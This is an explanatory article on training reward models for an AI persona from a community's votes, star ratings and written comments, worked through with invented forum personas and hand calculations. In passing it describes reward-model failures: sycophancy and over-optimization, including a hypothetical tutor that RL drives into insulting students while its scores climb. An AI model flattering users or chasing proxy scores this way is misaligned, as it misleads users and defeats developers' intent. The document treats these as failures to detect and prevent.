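# Training a reward model for an AI persona on a community's ratings and written feedback

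## What it means to train a persona on a community's judgments

A persona is the identity an AI system presents to people, made up of a name, a manner of speaking and a set of values that should stay the same from one conversation to the next. Developers can shape a persona by collecting people's judgments of its replies and training a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model scores replies, and the developers use the scores to change how the persona answers. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces it back to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

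In this invented example, a gardening forum has an AI persona called Moss. Its creators want it to be friendly and, above all, honest with members about their plants. One April, a member asks whether her fig tree, which lost every leaf to frost, is dead. The forum shows two replies side by side. In reply A, Moss commiserates, says figs are tougher than they look and tells her to keep hoping. In reply B, Moss tells her to scratch the bark with a fingernail, then wait until June if it is green underneath or dig the tree up if it is brown all the way down. Eleven members vote, seven for A and four for B, and a few explain why. One writes, "A sounds like Moss, B sounds like a manual." Another writes that B was the only reply with any information in it.

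The training data is made from those votes and comments. A rater is anyone, paid or not, whose vote, rating or comment is included in the data, and a dataset's rater pool is all of its raters.

### From votes to a changed persona

Before anybody votes, the developers need a model that can hold a conversation as Moss. They start from a pretrained language model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it further on examples of good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For the forum, the examples might be a few hundred replies that the founders write in Moss's voice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with answers written by paid contractors. The result is the first version of the policy, the standard name for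 the model that writes the replies.

The policy then writes several replies to the same prompt, and raters judge them. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine replies at a time. A ranking of four replies yields six preference pairs (two replies to one prompt, one of them marked as preferred), and a ranking of nine yields 36. Lambert argues in *Preference Data* that the replies should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models phrase things differently, though he concedes that the need for this is poorly documented. If he is right, votes on replies from last year's version of Moss are less useful for training this year's.

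The next step is to train the reward model, which is usually a copy of the fine-tuned policy with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Training adjusts the model until preferred replies tend to score higher than rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other. Because only the gap matters, adding five points to every score does not change the probabilities. The reward model can also be far smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to train policies of up to 175 billion. The reward model is useful because eleven gardeners cannot read everything Moss writes, and it can score replies that no rater has seen.

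In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model has seen only the sort of reply that the raters judged, and its scores for very different text may mean little. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy maximizes

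reward = score − β × log( p_now / p_start )

where p_now is the probability that the policy currently gives to the reply, p_start is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model gave it, and β sets how much drift costs. Averaged over the policy's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the name KL penalty.

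Suppose a reply scores 2.0 and training has made it ten times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 and the net reward is 1.77. If training makes the reply a thousand times as likely, the net reward falls to 1.31. With β at 0.5, the same thousandfold shift gives a net reward of −1.45, and a reply that raters like a bit less but that is closer to the policy's original behavior gets a higher net reward.

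*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the replies close to the text the reward model was trained on. For Moss, a collapse might mean that every answer opens with a joke the forum once loved. Over-optimization is the wider failure, where the policy is trained so far toward high scores that real raters like its replies less.

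Best-of-N uses the same reward model but doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If N is 16, the chance that at least one reply scores in the top tenth of what the policy tends to write is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. The forum has to generate sixteen replies for every one Moss sends, but it can easily restore the old Moss by turning best-of-N off.

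Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the ideal policy for the penalized objective above has an exact form. This policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If Moss could write only A or B, started with even odds, and A scored one point higher, the ideal policy would write A 73% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 0.5, and practically always with β at 0.1.

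Rafailov and colleagues then inverted the formula, which derives the ideal policy from scores, to derive scores from a policy. A reply's implied score is β × log(p_now/p_start), plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given prompt and so cancels when those replies are compared. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the implied score of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that because only the gap between the scores matters, training can make the chosen reply less likely too, provided the rejected one falls faster. DPO also leaves a community without a scorer separate from the persona, so members can't submit a reply and see its score as they could with a separate reward model.

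### What each form of feedback carries

The fig tree vote was a pairwise choice with optional comments. Communities and companies collect several other things, and each loses something.

| Form | What it tells | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two replies the rater prefers | How strongly, why, and whether either reply was any good |
| Stars | How good one reply seemed on a fixed scale | What the rater had in mind for comparison; one member's four is another's three |
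| Thumbs up or down | A direction, for almost no effort | Degree, reason, and the view of everyone who pressed nothing |
| Ranking | The order of several replies, hence many pairs | The size of the gaps |
| Edit | What the rater would have had the persona write | Which of the changes mattered, and whether other raters want them |
| Comment | The reason, in the rater's own words | A score that developers can compare across raters |

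The omission in the first row matters because, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, the chosen reply is often only better than the alternative shown, and both can be wrong. The vote between the fig replies would look the same if neither were sound gardening advice. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one reply. Early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie, but the developers reduced the answers to a winner and a loser before training. Star ratings are often converted to pairs too. One recipe matches the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

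Most products can hope to get little more than a thumbs up or down from users. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recommends thumbs as the main entry point, with no mandatory fields or text. This is sensible, but the developer has to guess what a missing rating means, and missing ratings follow a pattern. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on conversational models in production, reports that users often skip rating an early clarifying question and rate the final answer.

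Edits and comments take more work from the rater. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes a correction as feedback relative to a reply the rater has just seen, which makes it partly a comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts corrections with ordinary comparisons, where the rater passively observes the behavior and judges it. Free text carries the most information per judgment, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), which cites a finding that labelers take about three times as long to write it as to state a preference. Free text is also hard to fit into the RLHF pipeline, and its quality varies. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) contrasts users' colloquial, subjective remarks, which are cheap and plentiful, with professional reviewers' notes, which are precise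 but expensive, although a language model wrote both kinds for its experiment.

### Volunteers and hired raters

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that paid workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They selected them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for every task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors', since the researchers wrote the instructions and decided the edge cases.

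Moss's forum has no such apparatus. Members vote when they feel like it. People who can't stand Moss have probably stopped visiting and so don't vote, and some who stay may have grown fond of it. Such attachment can be strong. Lambert's *Lecture 13* recounts how OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and, after an intense backlash, restored it for paying users within about a day. A rater that attached to a persona may well vote for whichever reply feels most familiar, and "A sounds like Moss" could be an example.

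Members also don't share a definition of the task. One votes for the useful answer and another for the funny one, and nobody has written down which is right. Some members vote far more than others, too. If five members cast 400 votes each and 500 members cast two each, the five supply two thirds of the data. Developers can limit how much each person contributes. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, though that cap applied only to the prompts, not to judgments of the replies.

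Volunteers have one advantage when they judge replies to their own prompts. Like the member with the fig tree, they know what they were asking. A contractor judging replies to a stranger's prompt has to guess, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be wrong. But having people judge replies to their own prompts also risks rewarding sycophancy, meaning replies that agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. In a community, that person usually does. Lambert and colleagues asked in 2023 how volunteers compare with professionals, and whether professionals follow their instructions or their own values. Lambert still lists both questions as open in *Lecture 8*, a talk from his more recent course.

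### Prompt, constitution or votes

Votes are one indirect way to give a persona values. The easiest way is a prompt, a page of text that the developer supplies before each conversation, telling the model that it is Moss, that it is friendly and that it does not sugar-coat bad news. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. Lambert thinks it works remarkably well but lacks stability, and he contrasts it with what developers call "character training", which builds traits into the weights.

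A constitution is a written list of the values and traits that developers want a persona to have, used during training. In the method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own replies using these principles. A model also uses them to judge which of two replies is better, so the preferences come from a text instead of a crowd. A constitution doesn't guarantee the result, since behavior emerges from the whole training process, and Lambert remarks that some constitutions never yield a workable model. But people can read a constitution, so if Moss turns into a flatterer, members can point to the line it breaks.

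When a persona is trained on a community's votes, its values are whatever pattern the reward model has found in them. No written text states that pattern, and the members themselves may be unable to describe it. Company guidelines for hired raters fall somewhere between votes and written principles, because they are written down but raters apply them with their own judgment.

The case for votes rests on an old intuition, repeated by Lambert, that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Members who could never draft a constitution for Moss may still recognize when an answer sounds like Moss. But a rater's choice depends on the answer's helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, on the rater's taste and culture, and even on the layout of the screen, and a reward model reduces all of this to one number. Lambert also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point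 that what people choose can differ from what they prefer.

The seven members who chose the comforting fig reply may have seen something the founders' short description missed, that kindness belongs to Moss as much as candor does. Or they may simply have enjoyed reading the reply. The tally is seven to four in both cases, so the reward model learns the same thing.

Asking the same people again after training shows whether the model has fitted their judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what the developers care about. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which describes an early OpenAI project with hired raters, called this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason. Stiennon and colleagues recount that the raters liked the project's summaries while the researchers found them fairly poor. To learn whether a community's votes reflect the values its persona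 is meant to have, or only what these particular raters enjoy, developers need to look beyond the votes at how the persona behaves when the honest answer is unwelcome and what people outside the rater pool think of it.

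## From votes to a fitted reward model: a worked example

A reward model can learn from the forum's seven-to-four tally for Moss only after the tally is converted into training examples, and the choices made in that conversion change what the model learns. A second invented case, with made-up votes and numbers, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Flint is an AI history tutor for an online study group of 200 members. The group's founders want Flint to be blunt but fair.

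A member writes, "My essay says the Treaty of Versailles caused the Second World War. Is that a good thesis?" Flint produces three replies.

- Reply A: "No. The treaty is one cause, and you've left out the Depression and Hitler's own choices. Your paragraph on reparations is good, so keep it."
- Reply B: "No. One cause isn't an explanation. Start again."
- Reply C: "What a great start! You might also mention a few other factors if you have room."

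### The raw records

The group's database stores one row per judgment. Members give those judgments in several formats, because the founders kept changing the interface.

| Prompt | Replies shown | Rater | Judgment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles thesis | A, B | Member 017 | A | 3 March, 19:04 |
| Versailles thesis | A, B | Member 112 | B | 3 March, 21:40 |
| Fall of Rome | D, E, F, G | Member 045 | F, D, G, E (best first) | 5 March, 08:15 |
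| Wages after the Black Death | H | Member 045 | 3 stars | 9 March, 17:30 |
| Wages after the Black Death | J | Member 160 | 4 stars | 9 March, 20:11 |
| Revolutions of 1848 | K | Member 180 | Thumbs down | 12 March, 23:52 |
| Magna Carta | L, M | Member 066 | Tie | 14 March, 12:20 |

The developers can use the time column to find members who voted twice on the same pair and to work out which version of Flint wrote the replies. They should also log which reply appeared first on the screen, in case members favor the one they read first. Written comments need separate treatment because they give reasons as well as a preference.

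### Converting each format

A pairwise choice needs almost no conversion. Member 017's vote becomes one preference pair with A chosen and B rejected, and member 112's vote becomes the same pair reversed. Keeping both pairs lets the model learn that some preferences are stronger than others across the group. Keeping only the majority's choice would make a 30 to 10 vote identical to a 40 to 0 vote.

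A ranking of k replies contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, so Member 045's ranking of four replies gives six: F over D, F over G, F over E, D over G, D over E, and G over E. Because all six come from one person reading one set of replies, they carry less information than six separate votes. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it memorized the training examples and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them, so that a ranking of nine replies counts as much as a ranking of four.

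Developers don't have to use every pair. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators ranked five replies in each of about 35,000 role-play conversations, and the researchers built training pairs from the rankings in three ways. Pairing only neighbors in the ranking gave roughly 140,000 pairs, pairing the best and the worst reply with all the others gave 220,000, and using every pair gave 290,000. Training on neighbors alone failed to converge reliably, perhaps because adjacent replies differ so little. With the best-and-worst pairs, results improved quickly at first and then became unstable. With every pair, they improved for two passes through the data and got worse in the third. Filtering out uncertain judgments made training more stable in both of these cases.

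Ding and colleagues also report that even experienced annotators find a full ranking hard, so when they rechecked doubtful cases they asked only for the best and the worst reply. The study group could do this from the start. If a member picks the best and worst of four replies, that settles five of the six pairs, and the member doesn't have to rank the middle two.

Another option is to fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best reply overall, then of the best of those left, and so on. With only two replies, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes Plackett-Luce as the basis of the reward model for the Starling chatbots.

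Star ratings need more care because some members rate more harshly than others. Member 045 gave reply H three stars, and member 160 gave reply J four. Suppose member 045 averages 2.5 stars across everything she rates, and member 160 averages 4.5. Subtracting each member's average puts H half a star above its rater's average and J half a star below, so H now ranks higher than J. This correction assumes that both members saw replies of about the same quality. If member 045 happened to get Flint's worst answers, her low average doesn't reflect harshness, and the correction inflates her scores. Assigning replies at random helps, and so does pulling the averages of members with only a few ratings toward the group's average. Pairing two replies that the same member rated works best, because her harshness cancels out.

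Both replies in a pair must also answer the same prompt. If a reply giving a date gets five stars and an essay on the fall of Rome gets three, the difference may only reflect that the date was an easier question. A model trained on that pair would learn to give high scores to easy questions, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to a hard question.

Converting star ratings to pairs discards how far apart the ratings were. Meta kept some of this information for its Llama 2 models by adding a margin to the loss, which required a larger gap in score between replies rated 5 and 2 than between replies rated 4 and 2. Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after its benefits shrank at larger scale.

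A thumbs up or down applies to a single reply, so the developers usually can't build a pair from it. They can instead label each reply 1 or 0 and train a model to predict the probability of a thumbs up. Lambert describes the same method for training models to predict whether an answer is correct. Lambert also mentions Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains a policy directly on such labels. Lenient members are a problem here too, since someone who presses thumbs up on everything adds little information. For Flint, the blunt tutor, a thumbs down can also be ambiguous. Member 180 may have pressed it because Flint made a mistake about 1848, or because he disliked accurate criticism of his essay.

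The developers must also decide how to count ties. Suppose that, of 40 members comparing replies L and M, 18 prefer L, 10 prefer M and 12 call it a tie. If the developers drop the ties, L gets 64% of the votes. If they count each tie as half a vote for each reply, L gets 60%. They can also include a tie in the model as a third possible outcome, which is most likely when the two scores are equal and less likely as the gap between them grows. This method uses all the evidence, but the developers must also estimate how readily members call a tie.

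Dropping ties is common. A code example in *reward trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, filters them out before building the pairs. As a result, the reward model gets no examples of two equally good replies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models handle such replies. For example, when the prompt is to name a color of the rainbow, a good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer without scoring red much higher than green. The leading models on the benchmark scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100 on this part.

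### Fitting three scores by hand

Written out, with r for a reply's score, the Bradley-Terry model is:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a reply that wins three votes for every one it loses should score ln 3, or about 1.10, above its rival.

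To fit the scores, the developers need a measure of how badly the scores predict the votes. The usual measure is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

averaged over all the votes. If one reply is 2 points ahead, a vote for it costs 0.13 and a vote against it costs 2.13. If the scores are equal, any vote costs 0.69. The logarithm is there for a reason. Suppose 75% of members prefer A. Maximizing the average probability that the model gives to their votes would push the predicted probability all the way to 100%, because every step in that direction pleases three members and disappoints one. With the logarithm, confident mistakes cost so much that the best prediction is exactly 75%.

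Now suppose that 120 members each compare one pair of the Versailles replies, 40 to a pair.

| Pair | Votes | Winner's share | Gap implied by this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 30 to 10 | 75% | 1.10 |
| B against C | 24 to 16 | 60% | 0.41 |
| A against C | 32 to 8 | 80% | 1.39 |

No set of scores fits all three rows exactly, so the fitted scores are a compromise between them. If A is 1.10 above B and B is 0.41 above C, then A should be 1.51 above C, but the gap calculated from the votes is 1.39.

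Each vote pushes the preferred reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down by the same amount, and the push is larger when the current scores give that vote a lower probability. The total push on a reply is its actual wins minus the wins that the current scores predict, so the loss is lowest when every reply's predicted wins match its actual wins. A won 62 of its 80 comparisons, B won 34 and C won 24.

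We start with all the scores at zero, so the predicted number of wins is 40 for each reply. A has 22 more wins than predicted, B has 6 fewer and C has 16 fewer. Multiplying these differences by a small step size, say 0.03, moves A to 0.66, B to −0.18 and C to −0.48. We then recompute the predicted wins and repeat.

| Round | Gap, A over B | Gap, B over C | Predicted wins for A (actual: 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
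| Start | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 58.2 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 60.8 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.37 | 61.6 |
| Final | 1.06 | 0.37 | 62.0 |

We can check the final gaps by converting them back into votes. The gap of 1.06 between A and B gives A a 74.3% chance of winning each vote against B, which predicts 29.7 votes out of 40. A got 30. B should get 23.7 votes against C, and got 24. The gap of 1.43 between A and C predicts 32.3 votes for A, and A got 32. A's predicted total is 29.7 + 32.3 = 62.0, which matches its actual total, and the totals for B and C match too. The average loss per vote has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58.

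The votes don't determine the scores as precisely as the decimals imply. A standard 95% interval for the gap between B and C runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the group may have no real preference between the curt reply and the flattering one. This uncertainty matters for Flint because the choice between B and C reflects how much bluntness members want when neither reply is very useful.

Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so the votes can't determine the overall level of the scores. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by shifting all the scores until their contractors' written answers averaged zero. Members never compare an answer about Versailles with an answer about Rome, so each prompt could have a different shift without changing any prediction, and a higher score on the Rome answer is no evidence that Flint is better at Rome than at Versailles.

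A reply that wins every vote has no finite best score, because the loss keeps falling as its score rises. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses label smoothing, which treats each label as though it had a small chance of being wrong. The paper shows that this is equivalent to adding a small penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss, proportional to the gap between the winner's and loser's scores. With the chance of a wrong label set to 10%, as in the paper, the penalty stops the scores from moving apart once the gap reaches about 2.2, where the winner's predicted chance of winning is 90%.

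Some patterns of votes don't fit any set of scores. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 30 to 10, every reply has 40 wins and the best fit gives all three the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance for each reply in a pair, although the winner of each pair got 75% of the votes. Lambert points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, the classical basis for a single utility score, assumes consistent preferences. The preferences behind RLHF data can be cyclic like these, drift during labeling and combine several qualities in one number. The formula also gives the same result for 40 undecided members as for 30 who always want A and 10 who never do.

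### From a table of scores to a network

A table of three scores doesn't cover Flint's answers to new questions, so the developers need a function that can score any reply to any prompt. They use a language model with a new final layer, as the forum did for Moss. The language model represents the prompt and reply as long lists of numbers, one for each position in the text. The new layer multiplies each number in the last list by a weight and adds up the results to get the score.

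Training uses the same loss as the hand calculation, but all the scores now depend on the same weights, so 30 votes for reply A also change the scores of replies that nobody has voted on. The network may learn to score replies higher when Flint names the missing causes and gives credit where it is due. It may also learn to score longer replies higher, because the winning reply was the longest of the three.

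Lambert says most developers pass through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can help, and Ding and colleagues used two. The study group has to use test votes to decide how many passes to make, and it's easy to choose the wrong votes for the test.

### Choosing the test votes

Suppose the group has 6,000 pairs covering 1,000 prompts. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the votes, about 8 of the 40 votes on A against B end up in the test data and the other 32 stay in the training data. A network that has only memorized the winner will then score well on the test data. Splitting by prompt prevents this because all replies to a prompt stay in the same set.

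Splitting the data by rater tests whether the model has learned the group's taste or the habits of the members who vote most. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The drop is small, but OpenAI had screened and instructed all of these contractors, so the gap could be wider between a study group's regulars and its newcomers.

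Holding out a fifth of the prompts and a fifth of the members at once gives the hardest test. If the votes are evenly spread, 3,840 of the 6,000 pairs remain for training, and 240 involve both a new prompt and a new member. At an accuracy of around 70%, the margin of error on those 240 pairs is about six percentage points. A community of this size provides enough data to distinguish a good reward model from a useless one, but not enough to reliably detect a two-point improvement.

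Some researchers split by rater for another purpose, which is to fit a score to each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains on one set of users, then adapts the model to each new user with that person's own votes. In its experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, each new user supplied 50 pairs. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses far fewer. On one dataset, its accuracy was about 60% with one pair from each user, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth pair added nothing. Flint, however, is meant to have the same values with all 200 members, so it should not become gentler for members who like gentleness.

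### The ceiling on accuracy

On the pair A against B, the best possible reward model predicts A every time and matches 75% of the votes. More data or computing power can't improve on this, because 10 of the 40 members chose B. Across all three Versailles pairs, the majority side has 86 of the 120 votes, so the ceiling is 71.7%. The hand-fitted scores reach this ceiling, but somebody who saw only "72% accurate" might conclude that the model was mediocre.

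This ceiling can differ from the rate at which raters agree, though the two are easy to confuse. On a 75/25 pair, the best prediction is right 75% of the time, but two randomly chosen members agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair split them in the same proportion, that proportion would be about 84 to 16 and the ceiling would be 84%. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, the ceiling would be 72.6%. From the agreement rate alone, we can't tell whether their reward model's 72.4% accuracy is almost at the ceiling or more than ten points below it.

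To find out, the study group would need many members to vote on the same pairs, as they did for Versailles. That leaves fewer votes for new prompts, so collecting repeated votes on a few dozen test pairs and single votes on most training pairs seems a reasonable compromise.

The ceiling also makes it hard to compare accuracy across datasets. Ding and colleagues' reward model, RoleRM, scored 88% on their role-play benchmark, but they had first removed doubtful and defective pairs. In one sample of 1,000, only 172 passed both the automatic filter and the human annotators' review. It is unreasonable to expect 88% on raw votes from a community whose members disagree.

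### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one reply a 75% chance, members choose that reply about 75% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, the developers group the test pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's average probability with the actual share of votes.

Suppose that training has tripled all of Flint's scores. The order of the replies and the accuracy are unchanged, but the gap between A and B is now 3.18 instead of 1.06, so the model predicts a 96% chance that a member prefers a reply that only three quarters of members prefer. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which only picks the reply with the highest score. But in reinforcement learning, tripling the scores has the same effect on the ideal policy as cutting β, the strength of the KL penalty, to a third,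 so Flint would drift much further from its starting behavior than the developers intended.

Dividing all the scores by one number, chosen to minimize the loss on votes not used in training, corrects a uniform exaggeration like this. It won't help a model that is overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others.

### Length, formatting and other shortcuts

A reward model will use any feature that predicts the votes. Suppose the longer reply wins 65% of the study group's pairs. A model that only counts words would then be 65% accurate, about two thirds of the way from guessing (50%) to the 72% ceiling, without using any information about history. Headings and bullet points can also predict votes if members associate them with effort. Lambert's *Preference Data* also describes prefix bias, where the opening words have too much influence on the choice, and notes that verbosity and formatting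 habits are easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy.

The developers can check whether the reward model favors length by measuring its accuracy on the pairs where the shorter reply won. A model that always prefers the longer reply gets every one of these wrong. They can also pad good replies with filler and see whether the scores go up. To correct for length, they can include it as a separate term when they fit the votes, then leave that term out when they score Flint's replies. This works less well if longer answers are better. Reply A is longer than reply B partly because it tells the student what is missing, and the correction may remove some of the credit for that.

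Instructions to raters can also help. Ding and colleagues told their annotators that length does not indicate quality, and to mark down wordy or repetitive replies, typically those over about 80 words. That rule suits role-play, but for a history tutor it could create the opposite shortcut, where answers win just for being terse, and Flint's founders already like blunt ones.

A reward model can also learn shortcuts from differences in where the replies come from. In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, the good replies came from novels and scripts, while a model wrote many of the bad ones. Annotators sometimes marked down the human writing because it looked less polished. After the researchers used a language model to restyle the human replies to match the model-written ones, the rate of disagreement fell from 14.2% to 2.8%. If Flint's founders mix example answers they wrote themselves with Flint's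 output, the reward model may learn to recognize the founders' prose.

### How many votes, and on whose replies

Training a reward model from a plain language model takes a lot of data. RoleRM's training set included about 205,000 pairs from human annotators, plus a large amount of public preference data. Each member of the study group would need to provide over 1,000 pairs to match the number from annotators alone.

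Training a reward model takes much less new preference data if you start from a model already trained to judge replies. GRAM is a generative reward model that reads two replies together and answers with the letter of the better one. Wang and colleagues first trained it to write pairs of replies, without preference labels, and then trained it on general preference data. After further training on 3,000 pairs of summaries, it predicted people's choices between summaries with 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000 available pairs.

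A separate test compared two models trained on the same 5,000 labeled pairs. Accuracy was 56.5% for the model without the first stage of training and 71.6% for the one first trained on 100,000 unlabeled pairs of replies. Removing summaries from the unlabeled pairs lowered the latter to 67.4%, so most of the benefit carried over from other subjects.

For 200 members, 3,000 pairs is 15 votes each, which seems feasible, but Flint will probably need more. The qualities people look for in a summary, such as accuracy and completeness, also matter in general preference data. A preference for bluntness may be rare in that data, or the data may favor the opposite. General reward models struggle with personas. On Ding and colleagues' role-play benchmark, the public models' average accuracy ranged from 47% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

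A small specialized dataset doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs generally good replies that differ mainly in whether they meet one particular user's requirements. The best existing model was right at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. A Bradley-Terry reward model fine-tuned for the task was right 57.5% to 60.9% of the time, less often than most of the ready-made models. Every user in that dataset has different requirements, which makes it a harder case than a group voting on one persona. Still, Flint's founders should run a ready-made reward model on their test votes before they trust their own.

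If they do choose a ready-made model, a high benchmark score isn't enough to show that it will work for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark predict best-of-N results well. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy can end up much worse if the reward model was built on a different family of language models from the policy's own. A group with few votes may therefore do better to borrow a strong reward model and use it only for best-of-N, at least until it can train one from Flint's own family.

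Members should also vote on the current Flint's replies, as Lambert advises for any policy in training. Suppose the first version is timid, and the blunter reply wins in every pair. The reward model learns to score blunter replies higher. Reinforcement learning then makes Flint blunter than any reply in the data, until it tells students that their essays are worthless. The scores keep rising because no member had the chance to vote against an insult. Votes on another company's chatbot would not help if that chatbot never insults anyone. The developers need to collect new votes on Flint's replies after each round of training and refit the reward model before the next one. Meta did this on a much larger scale for Llama 2, whose preference data, according to Lambert, came in 14 stages.

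## How written comments become training data

From the votes, Flint's developers know which replies won, but not why. Some members explain. Suppose Member 088 asks Flint what the Rowlatt Act was, and whether General Dyer meant to kill people when his troops fired on a crowd in Amritsar in 1919. Flint answers:

"The Rowlatt Act of 1919 let the government of India detain people without trial. Students rush to moralize, so it helps to learn to read colonial sources properly before judging anyone. Amritsar is a sensitive subject, and historians interpret it differently."

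A rater compares two replies and votes for one because the other gets the Rowlatt Act wrong. In the comment box, she writes of the reply she chose, "Right, but it lectured me, and it dodged the question about the massacre."

Her comment praises the reply's accuracy and makes two complaints, and the vote records none of this. But the Bradley-Terry loss takes only a winner and a loser, so the developers have to convert the comment before they can train on it. They can label it, use it to rewrite the reply, train a model to write similar criticism, or combine it with other comments into a list of principles. They can also skip comments and use the member's next message as feedback.

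### Labels on named qualities

The developers first choose a few qualities, such as accuracy, tone and directness. A person or a language model then reads each comment and marks each quality as good (+1), bad (−1) or not mentioned. Member 088's comment becomes accuracy +1, tone −1, directness −1. The developers then train a reward model with three outputs, one per quality, and skip any quality in training that a comment doesn't mention.

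They still need one number to choose between replies, so they assign weights. With 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for tone and 0.3 for directness, the Amritsar reply scores 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0. It would score 0.4 without the lecture, and 1.0 if it also answered the question. If the founders decide that Flint should be more direct, they can raise the weight for directness without collecting new votes.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) skipped the coding step by asking annotators for the labels directly. Paid annotators working for the chip company NVIDIA rated each reply from one to five on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then compared two replies and wrote down their reason. A reward model with an output for each of the five qualities scored 92.4 out of 100 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tests in which the model must pick the better of two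 replies. A model trained on the helpfulness rating alone scored 93.0. The separate outputs did not make the model more accurate, but they let developers see whether a reply scored badly because it was wrong or because it was long.

An easy way to code comments is to search them for keywords. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), on a later dataset in the same series, counts a written reason as being about correctness if it contains a word such as "accurate". By this method, 49.4% of the reasons concern correctness, 49.5% coherence and 31.2% verbosity. The paper uses the method only to describe the dataset, and it is good enough for that. The keywords would make poor training labels, because "accurate" also appears in "not accurate", and few keyword lists would include "dodged".

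The usual mistake with this method is to count a quality as approved when the comment doesn't mention it. A member who writes only "wrong date" has not endorsed Flint's tone. How many qualities members mention also depends on how much the comment box lets them write. Annotators for the later dataset were limited to one or two sentences and wrote 215 characters on average. Annotators for the earlier dataset had no such limit, wrote 483 characters on average, and mentioned each of the qualities more often.

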